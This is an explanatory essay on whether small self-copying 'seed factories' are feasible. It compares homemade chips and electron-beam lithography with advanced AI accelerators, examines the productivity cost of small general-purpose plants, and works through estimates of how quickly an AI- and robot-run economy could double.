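InchFab's customers make products such as medical sensors and aerospace components, which sell in small numbers and don't need the finest features. Mitchell Hsing, the chief executive, told TechRadar that InchFab can often match the prices of a fab using eight-inch wafers, but that lithography remains its main limitation. Another company, Nanotronics, sells modular fabs that customers can ship to a site. Tom's Hardware's *Nanotronics promises modular, shippable chip fab facilities powered by Nvidia GPUs* warns that these fabs won't make computer processors or graphics chips soon.

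Universities have taken an approach closer to Open Source Ecology's. Students in Carnegie Mellon University's Hacker Fab project build their own lithography and deposition tools and publish the designs. The project makes it easier for other students to start from the point Zeloof reached, though like him, they still buy their wafers.

### How far homemade chips are from AI chips

Nvidia announced the B200, a widely used AI accelerator, in 2024. Newer accelerators have more transistors. The energy figures in this table are rough estimates.

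| | Z2 | Nvidia B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 100 | 208 billion |
| Smallest features | 10 micrometers | About 0.015 micrometers |
| Transistors per square millimeter | 42 | About 130 million |
| Energy to switch a transistor | Up to 5.6 picojoules | Roughly 0.0001 picojoules |

It would take 2.08 billion Z2 chips to match the B200's transistor count, even if every transistor worked. Together they would cover about 5,000 square meters, around two-thirds of a soccer field. It would take 208 million of the Minimal Fab's 1,000-transistor circuits.

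Enough Z2 chips to match the B200's transistor count would still be much slower. Intel's 4004, which has features the same size as the Z2's, carried out about 90,000 instructions a second on four-bit numbers. The B200 can do about 4.5 quadrillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers. Even if each 4004 instruction counted as a full operation, it would take 50 billion 4004s to match the B200's speed, with as many transistors as 1.1 trillion Z2 chips.

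Energy is just as large a problem. The energy needed to switch a transistor is approximately its capacitance multiplied by the square of the voltage. Zeloof measured a gate capacitance of less than 0.9 picofarads, so at 2.5 volts the energy is at most

0.9 × 2.5² ≈ 5.6 picojoules

If an eight-bit operation switches about 1,000 transistors, it would use 5.6 nanojoules with Z2 transistors. A B200 running at full speed draws about 1 kilowatt and uses 0.22 picojoules per operation, about 25,000 times less. Homemade chips that matched its speed would need 25 megawatts for the arithmetic alone. Sending signals among billions of separate chips would take much more power.

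A large model also needs memory to store its numbers. The B200 comes with 192 gigabytes of memory in separate chips. At one transistor per bit, as in ordinary computer memory, that is another 1.5 trillion transistors, seven times as many as in the processor.

### Could electron beams replace advanced lithography?

The most advanced fabs print their finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The machines are among the most complex ever built, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells them. An electron beam can draw even finer lines without a mask, using equipment that can be much simpler. A Hackaday reader suggested that Zeloof try an electron beam, since its slowness didn't matter for his project.

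Zeloof converted an old scanning electron microscope to draw patterns. His controller could aim the beam at 4,096 positions in each direction, which he found far too few. With positions 10 nanometers apart, the beam would cover a square only 41 micrometers wide before the stage had to move. At first he also could not turn the beam off completely between lines.

Better controls would solve these problems, but drawing is slow because the resist needs a certain number of electrons. The time to write one layer is

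t = D × A / I

Here D is the dose, the electric charge needed per unit of area, A is the area to be written, and I is the beam current. A reasonable dose for fine patterns is 100 microcoulombs per square centimeter. A 300-millimeter wafer has an area of 707 square centimeters, so writing one layer with a pattern that covers half the surface takes 0.035 coulombs. A fine beam might carry one nanoampere, and at that current it would take more than a year to deliver the charge.

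An advanced chip may have about 20 layers that need this precision. Cheaper optical machines print the rest. The table compares three ways to pattern those layers on an 800-square-millimeter chip. The times exclude alignment and handling.

| Method | One layer of a wafer | 20 layers of one large chip |
|---|---|---|
| One beam, 1 nanoampere | 409 days | 93 days |
| Many beams, 1 microampere in total | 9.8 hours | 2.2 hours |
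| EUV, 200 wafers an hour | 18 seconds | About 6 seconds |

More current would make a single electron beam write faster, but electrons repel each other and blur the pattern. A lower dose would also speed up writing but make it less accurate. At 100 microcoulombs per square centimeter, a spot 10 nanometers wide receives about 620 electrons, and this number varies randomly by about 4 percent. With a tenth of the dose, it varies by about 13 percent, so more spots come out wrong.

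Using many beams at once is the best solution, and it already works. Chipmakers write the masks for optical lithography with machines that have more than 250,000 beams. The company Multibeam has shipped a production system that writes directly on wafers with several electron columns. Converge Digest's *Multibeam Raises $31M for its Expand E-Beam Lithography* reports interest from manufacturers who want alternatives or additions to optical lithography. One of Multibeam's investors, quoted in Pulse 2.0's *Multibeam*, sees great potential in wiring finished chips together, where the lines are much wider than those inside an AI chip.

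A B200 accelerator contains two large chips, so an electron-beam machine with a one-microampere beam, running all year, could pattern enough chips for almost 2,000 accelerators. One EUV machine could pattern enough for about 2.6 million. Electron beams are therefore a poor replacement for EUV in mass production, but slow writing alone would not stop a determined group from making a few thousand advanced chips.

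Other parts of the process might prevent a small workshop from making these chips. A fab for them has to deposit and etch layers only a few atoms thick, over hundreds of steps, with almost no defects. It also depends on know-how that its engineers may never have written down. A machine with 250,000 beams is complex equipment for a small workshop, since it needs precise electronics and many chips to steer the beams.

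### Chips for machines and chips for AI models

Electron beams look much more practical for the chips that control machines. A simple microcontroller, a small computer on one chip, might have an area of two square millimeters and 180-nanometer features, which are coarse enough for a beam of perhaps 10 nanoamperes. At the same dose and coverage, each layer would take 100 seconds, and 20 layers would take 33 minutes. Optical projection would be faster, but one beam could pattern about 43 microcontrollers a day, enough for a workshop that builds a few machines a week.

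Most machines don't need better chips. To control a lathe or 3D printer, a chip has to read a few sensors and send motors up to several thousand pulses a second. Hobby printers did this for years with eight-bit microcontrollers, and Zeloof's electron-beam controller includes one. Even cruder processors can be useful. The MOS Technology 6502, which ran the Apple II in the 1970s, had about 3,500 transistors and 8-micrometer features. The Z2's features are nearly that small, and Ellery's plan to use vacuum tubes on the Moon would allow much larger switches.

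Memory is a bigger obstacle than the processor. The simplest fast memory uses six transistors per bit, so one kilobyte needs about 49,000, 14 times as many as the 6502. A small factory could store long programs on tape or magnetic rings and keep only a few instructions on the chip, but its machines would be slow. JAXA's 1,000-transistor circuit is well short of a complete microcontroller. The industry passed that point in the 1970s, so the remaining problems are yield and cost rather than unknown physics.

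A large AI model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, needs about 200 billion operations to produce each word or part of a word. At one operation per instruction, a 4004 would take 26 days. A B200 could do the same arithmetic in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, though fetching the parameters from memory takes longer.

Chips with 180-nanometer features fall between these extremes. Their transistors are about 12 times as long as the B200's and run at about 2.6 times the voltage. If capacitance is proportional to length, each operation takes roughly 80 times as much energy. A group with enough of these chips could run a large model, but matching a single B200 would take about 80 kilowatts and several square meters of silicon. Almost no one could train a new model with such chips, because training can occupy tens of thousands of accelerators for months.

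A seed factory therefore needs advanced chips only if AI runs it. Feynman's Autofac would keep its AI in a distant data center, so the machines on site could work with just microcontrollers, cameras and radios. An AI-run factory without a link to a data center would have to import accelerators, which would add almost nothing to its freight because the silicon in a B200 weighs about 3 grams. If the imports stopped, the factory might be able to make cruder replacements for its microcontrollers, but it would have to keep its existing accelerators working for as long as it could.

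## What small general-purpose toolkits cost in productivity

Using general-purpose tools in place of specialized ones reduces output per machine or per hour, a loss called the productivity penalty. For example, electron beams can draw any chip pattern without a mask, but even a machine with many beams takes about 2,000 times as long as an EUV machine to pattern one layer of a wafer.

The penalty varies widely. Thwaites's toaster cost about 300 times the shop price, but Open Source Ecology's builders make tractors and brick presses for less than commercial ones cost. They buy the engines, pumps and valves from specialized factories, so their own tools only have to cut and weld steel.

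Small general-purpose toolkits are less productive mainly for three reasons: a small workforce cannot divide its labor finely, flexible machines lose time to setup and slow processes, and some kinds of plant are wasteful at small sizes.

### The pin factory

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith described a workshop where ten men made pins. The chapter, available as Econlib's *Of the Division of Labor*, lists about 18 pin-making operations, such as drawing the wire, cutting it and grinding the point. The men made more than 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. Smith thought that an untrained man working alone could not have made 20 a day, and might not have made one. By that estimate, his output would have been lower by a factor of 240 to 4,800.

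These figures exaggerate the penalty for a competent generalist, because the man working alone was also untrained. Smith's figures for nails are a better guide. A blacksmith who had never made nails could make 200 or 300 bad ones a day. One who had made them before, but not as his main work, could make 800 to 1,000, while boys who had done nothing else made more than 2,300. Each of them did the whole job alone, from working the bellows to forging the head, so the difference came from practice. The boys made only 2.3 to 2.9 times as many nails as the experienced generalist.

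Smith gave three reasons why divided labor produces more: workers become more skilled, they lose less time switching tasks, and they invent machines for their narrow jobs. In his example, a boy who had to open and close a valve on an early steam engine tied a string from the valve's handle to another part of the engine, which then worked the valve for him. Specialized machines probably matter most for a seed factory, since they can raise output far more than practice alone can.

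### Setup time and slow processes

Before a general-purpose machine can start a new job, someone has to load a program, clamp the material and fit the right cutter. If setup takes S minutes and cutting takes r minutes per part, each part in a batch of n takes S/n + r minutes. With an hour of setup and three minutes of cutting, a single part takes 63 minutes, but parts in a batch of 100 take 3.6 minutes each. A shop that is copying itself needs only one or two of most parts, so it loses much of its time to setup. It could make parts for several copies at once, but would then have to wait longer for the first copy.

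Machines that combine several processes also need time to change between them. Goudswaard and colleagues report that switching by hand between printing and milling on Galen, an earlier machine from the Bristol student projects, took so long that the next team built an automatic tool changer.

Around 2002, Japanese chipmakers planned small fabs with multipurpose tools. Yamaguchi, who worked for an equipment maker, wrote in *Japan explores the minifab manufacturing model* that ordinary tools would have sat partly idle in these fabs and used 1.5 times as much power per batch. The planners hoped to reduce the number of etching machines from nine to five by using each for several processes, but workers would have to clean and recondition the chambers between jobs. Yamaguchi expected such a fab to need about 45 percent less investment than a conventional large one, but to produce far fewer chips.

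3D printing avoids most of the setup but is slow, whereas injection molding fills a mold in seconds once someone has made the mold. If the mold costs F, each molded part costs m and each printed part costs p, the total costs are equal when

n = F / (p − m)

*Modular Mechanism Design Optimization in Large-Scale Systems with Manufacturing Cost Considerations* (2025) explains that beyond this break-even point, the unit cost of mass production keeps falling toward the cost of the material, while the cost of making parts individually hardly changes.

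The first RepRap design, Darwin, has 20 diagonal brackets that take 0.45 hours each to print. If the plastic for each bracket costs 20 cents and printing costs $1 an hour, each bracket costs 65 cents. If a mold costs $2,000 and each molded bracket costs 25 cents, molding would break even at 5,000 brackets, enough for 250 printers.

For a factory meant to grow quickly, machine time would matter more than money. If the mold takes 100 hours to make and each molded bracket takes 30 seconds, molding saves time after about 226 brackets, enough for 11 printers. If the factory must also spend 1,000 hours building the molding machine, molding saves time only after about 2,490 brackets, enough for 125 printers. A population that started with one printer would pass 125 at its seventh doubling. A flexible tool like the printer is therefore a good choice at the start, but a growing factory should soon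 replace it for the parts it makes most often.

### The six-tenths rule

For early cost estimates, engineers often assume that the cost of a plant rises with about the 0.6 power of its capacity:

cost₂ / cost₁ = (capacity₂ / capacity₁)^0.6

By this rule, doubling a plant's capacity raises its cost by only about 52 percent. Moore's *Economies of Scale* (1959) examined the evidence for the rule in metal processing and chemicals. The rule is only approximate. Seoul National University's *Estimation of Capital Costs* gives exponents from 0.5 to 0.85, averaging 0.6, and an accuracy of 25 to 50 percent.

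Much of the effect comes from geometry. Mark Jones demonstrates this with folded paper cups in *Why Big Always Wins*. A sheet twice as wide has four times the area but makes a cup that holds eight times as much. Eight small cups therefore need twice as much paper and eight times as much folding as one large cup that holds the same total volume. Likewise, the material needed to build a tank tends to rise with the two-thirds power of its volume.

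Under the rule, a plant with a thousandth of the capacity costs about 1/63 as much, since 1,000^0.6 is about 63. It therefore needs about 16 times as much capital per unit of output (1,000/63). This multiple depends heavily on the exponent.

| Exponent | Cost of a plant 1/1,000 the size | Capital per unit of output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/32 | 32 times |
| 0.6 | 1/63 | 16 times |
| 0.67 | 1/100 | 10 times |
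| 0.85 | 1/355 | 2.8 times |
| 1 | 1/1,000 | The same |

A factor of a thousand is also a large extrapolation for a rule based on ordinary plants. A lecturer in an MIT OpenCourseWare course explains that a similar formula for nuclear reactors becomes unreliable at very small sizes, although large reactors still have a geometric advantage.

Higher capital costs slow growth because the factory has to build more equipment for each unit of new capacity. If a full-size industry could make equipment worth as much as its existing stock every year, and put each new machine to work at once, it would double in ln 2 years, or about 0.69 years. With 16 times as much capital per unit of output, doubling would take about 11 years, and wear makes the difference much larger.

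| Share of equipment that wears out each year | Doubling time, full-size plants | Doubling time, plants 1/1,000 the size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 years | 11 years |
| 5 percent | 0.73 years | 53 years |
| 10 percent | 0.77 years | Never, because the stock shrinks |

This case is extreme because it applies the rule to every machine. If only a quarter of the equipment by value had the sixteenfold penalty, the doubling time without wear would be about 3.3 years. The penalty would also shrink as the factory grew. Each tenfold increase in plant size reduces capital per unit of output by a factor of 2.5, so a seed factory would gain a lot by replacing its smallest furnaces and tanks with larger ones early.

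### China's backyard furnaces

In 1958 China began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign for rapid industrialization. The government decided to double steel output in a single year, from 5.35 million to 10.7 million tons, according to Peking Review's *Round the Week* (1959). Mao Zedong urged everyone to help, and peasants built huge numbers of small furnaces.

The historian Donald Wagner, in *Background to the Great Leap Forward in Iron and Steel*, argues that most accounts confuse these "furnaces of the masses" with three more serious technologies: small modern blast furnaces, large traditional ones and very small traditional ones. Modern furnaces at large plants have volumes of 1,500 to 3,000 cubic meters. The small modern ones were typically 50 to 80 cubic meters, and the traditional ones in the Dabieshan mountains were about 0.4. Chinese planners estimated in 1957 that, with supporting facilities,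 an 80-cubic-meter furnace would cost 25,000 yuan and a 50-cubic-meter one would cost 18,000. These estimates imply that cost rose with volume to the power of about 0.7, close to the six-tenths rule.

The small furnaces produced a lot of iron in 1958, but about half of it was unsuitable for steel, according to official figures that Wagner cites. Modern plants made 9.5 million tons of pig iron, the crude iron from a blast furnace. Small furnaces made about 4 million tons that steelmakers could use and another 4 to 5 million fit only for simple tools. The Chinese news site SHINE reports that only 8 million tons of that year's steel, about 75 percent, was usable.

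The quality was poor partly because many small furnaces burned mineral coal, which left too much sulfur in the iron, while charcoal furnaces threatened the forests. Lack of skill was another reason. Like Thwaites with his smelter, the operators had to judge conditions by color, sound and smell, which took a long apprenticeship to learn. Wagner reports that even among 104 small works using traditional methods, a ton of pig iron cost from 108 to 852 yuan. The average was 250 yuan, about five months' pay for an industrial worker.

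The campaign also took workers away from farms. An, Li and Yang (2001) report in *China's Great Leap* that the agricultural workforce fell by 38 million between 1957 and 1958, and that grain sometimes rotted in the fields. MacroPolo (2018) writes that about 100 million people, 40 percent of the workforce, were making steel in 1959, up from fewer than 4 million before the campaign. That is probably too high for the furnaces alone. An and colleagues' similar figure includes irrigation and land reclamation workers, and Wagner says the mass furnace campaign lasted only a couple of months in late 1958. Output per worker therefore can't be calculated reliably.

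Grain output fell by 15 percent in 1959 and 16 percent in 1960, and the famine killed an estimated 18 to 30 million people. An and colleagues attribute 29 percent of the fall in output to the diversion of labor and other resources, and 52 percent to the government taking too much grain from peasants. Two of those colleagues, Li and Yang, later reduced the share they attributed to government policies from over 80 percent to 61 percent in *The Great Leap Forward*. The backyard furnaces were only one part of the diversion, and Wagner thinks the furnace campaign itself had no major consequences.

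The mass furnaces are therefore weak evidence about small plants run by competent people, since politics and inexperience would have ruined many larger projects too. The experienced ironmakers' choices are more informative. At one commune in Dabieshan, several hundred traditional furnaces made only 700 tons of pig iron, and by the end of 1959 the works had replaced most of its 0.4-cubic-meter furnaces with ones reported to be 3 cubic meters. The government's August 1959 count of small furnaces included only those of at least 6.5 cubic meters. The smallest furnaces had made the most sense in isolated places with poor transport, which is also where a seed factory would be most useful.

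### Where small machines do well

However, Goudswaard and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Wittbrodt and others, which found that a cheap 3D printer could save an American household hundreds to thousands of dollars a year and pay for itself in as little as four months. A $500 printer would have to save its owner $125 a month to do that.

That is plausible for someone who regularly prints things that are expensive in shops. But the comparison is with retail prices, which include packaging, delivery and the shop's margin, so it does not show that printing is as efficient as molding. A household can save money with a slow machine if its time is free and it needs only one of each item. A remote factory would have an even stronger reason to print, because it would otherwise have to pay for freight.

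Mass production can also make small plants cheaper. *Small Modular Infrastructure* argues that learning from building many small units generally matches the capital savings from building a few large ones. Under the six-tenths rule, for the thousandth small plant to match a large plant's cost per unit of capacity, the cost of each small plant would have to fall by about 24 percent every time the number built doubled. At 20 percent, which some industries have achieved, the penalty would fall from sixteenfold to about 1.7-fold. A seed factory would start without this experience, but copying the same machines thousands of times would be a good way to gain it.

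Jones objects that a company that mass-produces small plants could always make each one slightly bigger. Car makers build millions of pickup trucks, yet mines still buy giant trucks that each do the work of 125 to 200 pickups. This is a good argument about moving ore, but it is less convincing for jobs in which size brings little benefit.

A lathe one-fifth the size of another cuts five times as much metal per kilogram of machine, which is why Feynman made the Autofac so small.

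Melting metal is the opposite, because a small batch has more surface per kilogram and so loses heat faster. A cubic meter of molten steel weighs about 7 tonnes and has 6 square meters of surface. A cube 10 centimeters wide weighs about 7 kilograms and has ten times as much surface per kilogram. If the furnace lining lets through 10 kilowatts per square meter, the large batch cools by about 0.6°C a minute and the small one by about 6°C. Steel that starts 50°C above its freezing point would stay liquid for about 80 minutes in the large batch and 8 in the small one.

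Foundries can melt a few kilograms at a time by heating the metal continuously, but this uses more energy per kilogram than melting larger batches. Feynman guessed that melting less than a cubic meter of steel at once would not make sense. His plan sensibly combines small machine shops with a much larger steel mill.

### The dispute over the Autofac

One critic of Feynman's proposal argued that the whole industrial economy is already a self-copying machine, and that the Autofac is the same machine with arbitrary restrictions. Manufacturers use plastic covers because they are cheaper than steel ones, and carbide cutters because they are worth the extra trouble. Specialists had made these choices for good reasons, and the critic did not see why discarding them would make anything cheaper.

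Another commenter pointed out that some simplifications do little harm. An economy without pianos, piano makers or piano teachers would be sadder, but slightly simpler and probably more productive. The Autofac would give up some products in this way, but it would also give up the best ways of making others, which is a different kind of simplification.

Feynman replied that he aimed to reduce replication time, rather than size, cost or complexity. He accepted one economic condition, that an Autofac's output must be worth more than its inputs. He did not want to repeat Soviet industry, much of which, he said, turned expensive resources into less valuable products.

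Exponential growth makes this reply much stronger. He puts the copying time at 5 weeks for an Autofac and 25 for a full-size robot shop. If both started with the same mass of machinery but Autofacs produced only a tenth as much useful output per tonne, they would match the full-size shops' output after about 21 weeks, when they had completed 3.3 more doublings.

But this works only if the inefficiency does not slow the copying. If the Autofacs also took ten times as long to make their own parts, their copying time would be 50 weeks and they would never catch up. Each simplification therefore has to be judged separately by how much it slows copying. Replacing a plastic cover with sheet steel wastes metal and energy but may add little time. Replacing carbide cutters with steel ones slows most of the cutting, so it would be better to import the carbide, which weighs very little. Unit cost would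 also matter more if the factory had to earn the money for its imports, because wasted inputs would leave less to pay for the next copy.

### What free AI labor would change

AI would nearly eliminate two of Smith's three reasons for dividing labor. If one robot learned to make nails as fast as the boys in his example, its developers could copy the skill to every other robot of the same kind. A general-purpose robot could be an expert in every trade, and it would not waste time "sauntering" between jobs, as Smith complained workers did. But specialized machines would keep their advantage. AI might design them quickly, but the factory would still have to spend time and materials building them.

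Setup time would shrink less. AI could write the next cutting program during the current job, but a robot would still have to clamp the metal, change the cutter and measure the result. If that physical work takes 20 minutes of the one-hour setup in the earlier example, a single part would take 23 minutes instead of 63, which is still about seven times as long as a part in a batch of 100. Printing would hardly speed up, because the nozzle can melt and lay down plastic only so fast.

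Cheap labor could remove much of the extra cost of operating small plants. *Small Modular Infrastructure* argues that large power plants are cheaper to operate mainly because they need less labor, an advantage that automation can eliminate. *An Optimal Multiple Stopping Approach to Infrastructure Investment Decisions* (2015) cites a study of four ways of generating electricity, in which size had no significant effect on operating costs other than labor.

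Even if folding took no labor, Jones's eight small cups would need twice as much paper as one large cup. A thousand small tanks would need ten times as much metal as one large tank with the same total capacity, shape and wall thickness, and hot ones would lose ten times as much heat. The factory would also have to build its robots. If each of a thousand small furnaces needed its own, it would have to build a thousand, while one large furnace might need only a few dozen.

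## How fast self-copying industry could double

Small plants use capital less efficiently, so a useful benchmark for any seed factory is an industry whose plants are already full size. If robots and AI did all the work, the mines, steel mills, power stations and machine shops of a country like the United States would together form a system that copies itself. Researchers can estimate how fast it would double from government records of what each industry makes and how much equipment it uses.

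### Two quick estimates

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar give two rough estimates in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). Both assume today's machines, run by cheap and capable AI.

One way to estimate the doubling time is to compare the value that factories produce with the value of their buildings and equipment. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If they made only factories and machines, they would double that capital in about 2.1 years (5.4/2.6).

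Forethought prints these amounts in billions, but they must be trillions. Damon Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses data from the same agency, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), and puts all US private plant and equipment at about $27 trillion. Forethought also prints the formula inverted, as output divided by capital. Neither error changes the result.

The 2.1 years is strictly a payback time. If new machines start work as soon as they are ready, capital grows at a continuously compounded rate of 48 percent a year and doubles in ln 2/0.48, or 1.4 years. If 10 percent of the equipment wears out each year, doubling takes 1.8 years. Forethought also adjusts for construction time, which is often more than a year for complex factories, and for labor, which accounts for very roughly half the cost of making capital. But automated factories could run day and night, and better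 management by AI might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. With these adjustments, Forethought estimates a doubling time of about a year or less.

The other estimate is how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and twice as productively would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

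That cost includes only a small charge for the factory that built the robot. If owners normally spread a factory's cost over ten years, but a robot industry that doubles every year has to recover it in one, the charge rises tenfold. Building factories quickly also costs more. Forethought therefore raises its estimate of the doubling time to one or two years, then lowers it to about one year because AI would make engineering cheaper.

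These adjustments are guesses, and Forethought's conclusions range from "on the order of a year" to "a few years." Production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has at times doubled about every two years, while the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

### An equation for a whole economy

Neither estimate accounts for the whole supply chain. Factories cannot keep doubling unless mines, power stations and builders keep up, and power stations need a lot of capital for each dollar of output. Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, therefore used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to calculate the von Neumann growth rate. This is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests all its output. It is named after John von Neumann, who also designed the self-copying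 constructor.

An imaginary economy with two industries shows how the calculation works. One industry makes materials and the other makes machines, including the robots that do all the work.

- Each dollar of materials uses up 20 cents of materials and requires $2 of machines.
- Each dollar of machines uses up 40 cents of materials and requires $1 of machines.
- A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

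Let m be the yearly output of materials, k the yearly output of machines and g the growth rate. The two industries use up all the materials, so

m = 0.2m + 0.4k, which gives m = 0.5k

The stock of machines is worth 2m + k. New machines must replace the tenth that wears out and expand the stock by a fraction g:

k = (0.1 + g)(2m + k)

Substituting 0.5k for m gives k = (0.1 + g) × 2k, so g = 0.4. The economy therefore doubles in ln 2/0.4 ≈ 1.7 years. The table shows a check of this result with actual amounts.

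| | Materials industry | Machine industry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly output | $50 | $100 | $150 |
| Materials used up | $10 | $40 | $50 |
| Machines in use | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| Machines worn out | $10 | $10 | $20 |

The machine industry makes $100 of machines. Replacements take $20, and the other $80 expands a stock of $200 by 40 percent.

If every plant ran twice as many hours, each dollar of output would need half as many machines. The equation would become k = (0.1 + g) × k, so g would rise to 0.9 and the economy would double in about nine months. The growth rate would more than double because this example, like Binder's main calculation, assumes that machines wear out at the same yearly rate however many hours they run.

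For a real economy, the same balance applies to every product i:

xᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢⱼ + dᵢⱼ + g·bᵢⱼ) xⱼ

Here xᵢ is the yearly output of product i. For each dollar of its output, industry j uses up aᵢⱼ of product i, needs dᵢⱼ to replace worn-out equipment, and has bᵢⱼ built into its plant. The von Neumann growth rate is the value of g at which all these equations hold at once. The solution also gives the mix of industries that can sustain that rate.

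### What the American data give

Binder solved the equations for 398 products, using American tables for 2017. The rates in this table are per year and compound continuously, so 0.79 means that output grows to about 2.2 times its size in a year. "Emergency" means that plants run around the clock, as in wartime, but still stop for maintenance. "Nonstop" is a theoretical maximum with no stoppages.

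| Assumption, added to those above it | Emergency rate | Doubling time | Nonstop rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor costs nothing | 0.85 | 0.82 years | 1.38 | 0.50 years |
| Industry pays for robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.88 years | 1.26 | 0.55 years |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 0.70 | 0.99 years | 1.20 | 0.58 years |
| Construction and delivery take time | 0.59 | 1.2 years | 0.95 | 0.73 years |
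| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years | 0.57 | 1.2 years |

The cost of robots and computers has surprisingly little effect on the doubling time. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot working almost full time does $260,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in about six weeks. Making robots would take only 1.4 percent of the economy's output, and data centers 0.5 percent. Machinery would rise from 1.1 to 17 percent of output, and construction from 4.7 to 19.5 percent. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the economy would still double in 1.5 years, before accounting for depletion and delays.

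Metals would not run short quickly. Over the first few doublings, poorer ores might double or triple the capital needed to mine copper and nickel, but mining is such a small industry that this would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02. Oil is a bigger problem, because quadrupling the capital stock would use up most of the world's reserves.

The depletion row may understate how much switching to other energy sources would slow growth. In separate calculations that leave out construction delays, *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a growth rate of 0.45 for an economy running on solar power and batteries, and 0.50 for one running on nuclear power. If delays slowed the solar economy by the same proportion as in the table, its rate would fall to about 0.38, a doubling time of 1.8 years. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) likewise puts the doubling time without fossil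 fuels closer to two years than one.

Delays matter because the economy keeps growing while a factory is under construction, so the finished factory is a smaller share of the total than when work began. For a single product with a delay of L years, the growth rate is

g = g₀ × e^(−gL)

where g₀ is the rate without delays. If g₀ is 0.79 and all equipment arrives half a year late, g is about 0.59, close to the 0.58 in Binder's full model. A two-year delay would reduce it to 0.37. Binder's table assumes one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Because builders use materials gradually, the average delay is about half the construction time.

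The consumption row implies that people consume a little under half of what the economy could reinvest. Binder's article gives a shorter doubling time, 20 months, for an economy that reinvests half. That figure seems to leave out depletion and delays, since it is about twice the 10 or 11 months in the second row.

The general result is not specific to American industry. Using less detailed data and assuming free labor and current working hours, 16 rich countries average 0.54 a year, the same as the United States on that basis. But these countries use similar methods, so the comparison cannot show whether the method itself is biased.

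Estimates based on the BEA's tables may overstate growth because of how the BEA values equipment. A machine halfway through its life may be worth half its original price but still produce as much as a new one. In a fast-growing economy nearly all machines are new, so each dollar of output may need more capital than the tables suggest.

### Starting from today's economy

These rates apply only to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy makes many consumer goods and services but relatively few machine tools, and almost no robots that could run a factory without people. Binder also modeled the transition from today's economy to that mix. In the model, electricity output takes about four years to double and two more to double again, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

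Machinery and metals could expand faster because they start out so small compared with what rapid growth requires. Electricity would expand more slowly because it already supplies the whole economy and needs a lot of capital to expand. Scrapping existing buildings and equipment for reuse would save only a few months, because most are in use or, like houses, of little help in building factories.

Before there are enough robots, AI might also raise output by directing human workers. Forethought estimates that workers could become about twice as productive and firms three times as well run, and that twice as many people might do manual work. It rounds the combined effect to a tenfold increase in physical output. This looks too optimistic, because the best firms owe some of their advantage to better equipment and locations, which other firms can't copy through advice alone. Workers would also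 need more machines and materials to produce ten times as much, however well organized they were.

### Faster methods and the energy limit

Factories built for robots would not need offices, cafeterias or driver's cabs. AI could also run average plants more like the best ones. When the economy doubles every year, it is a thousand times larger by a machine's tenth year of service, so that year adds almost nothing. It is therefore better to build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, as Binder discusses in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*.

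If robots make labor cheap, some old methods would also become attractive again. For decades, American industry replaced workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but increased the capital needed per ton of steel. A steel mill from 1947, with more workers and less machinery, might therefore support faster growth than a modern one. With such changes, Binder's central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

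This estimate is less reliable than the one for 2017 methods. Only 97 of the 398 products were similar enough across the decades to compare, and steel or machines from an old process may not meet modern requirements. Delays would also reduce the gain. With a half-year delay, doubling g₀ from 0.79 to 1.58 in the formula above raises growth only from 0.59 to 0.97.

Experience could speed up growth further. From past cost reductions in other industries, Forethought estimates that the number of robots might double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The next three would take half a year each, then a quarter, and the total time would be

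3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + ... = 6 years

In theory, the number of robots would become infinite after six years, but physical limits would slow growth before then. Energy is one of the most basic limits.

If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, it repays its energy in ten days. If all the panels' energy went into making more panels, their number could grow by at most 10 percent a day, doubling in about a week. In general, the growth rate cannot exceed 1 divided by the energy payback time. For American industry running on present-day solar power, Binder puts the payback time at about 1.6 years, which limits growth to 0.64 a year.

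He then designed a much lighter power system that would last only a year. Thin plastic sheets of solar cells would lie on the ground, and batteries would store energy by turning iron ore into iron and back into a rust-like compound. With 1,000-kilometer transmission lines, the system could produce as much energy in about ten days as was needed to build it. With factories and delays included, the fastest doubling time would be about 16 days.

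That is a limit on energy production rather than a forecast for industry as a whole. Factories do not yet make these solar cells on a large scale, and researchers have tested one of the battery's catalysts for only hundreds of hours. Chips and robots need much longer supply chains than plastic sheets do and could easily slow growth more.

### Why the model cannot size a seed

Every coefficient in Binder's equations is a ratio, so a dollar of steel needs the same amount of machinery and fuel whether the economy makes one ton or a billion. This assumption, called constant returns to scale, is reasonable for an economy that already has full-size plants in every industry. But it gives a small workshop the same doubling time as the whole United States, which has about $34 trillion of productive capital in Binder's model, including roads and other public infrastructure.

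*The AI Industrial Explosion* states that its maximum rate applies whether an economy grows out of an existing one or starts from scratch. That is true only if the new economy is large enough to use the same production methods as efficiently.

By the six-tenths rule, plants with a thousandth of the usual capacity need about 16 times as much capital per unit of output. If this applied to the materials industry in the two-industry example, each dollar of materials would require $32 of machines instead of $2. The balance would become k = (0.1 + g) × 17k, making g about −0.04. The economy would shrink by about 4 percent a year because machines would wear out faster than it could replace them.

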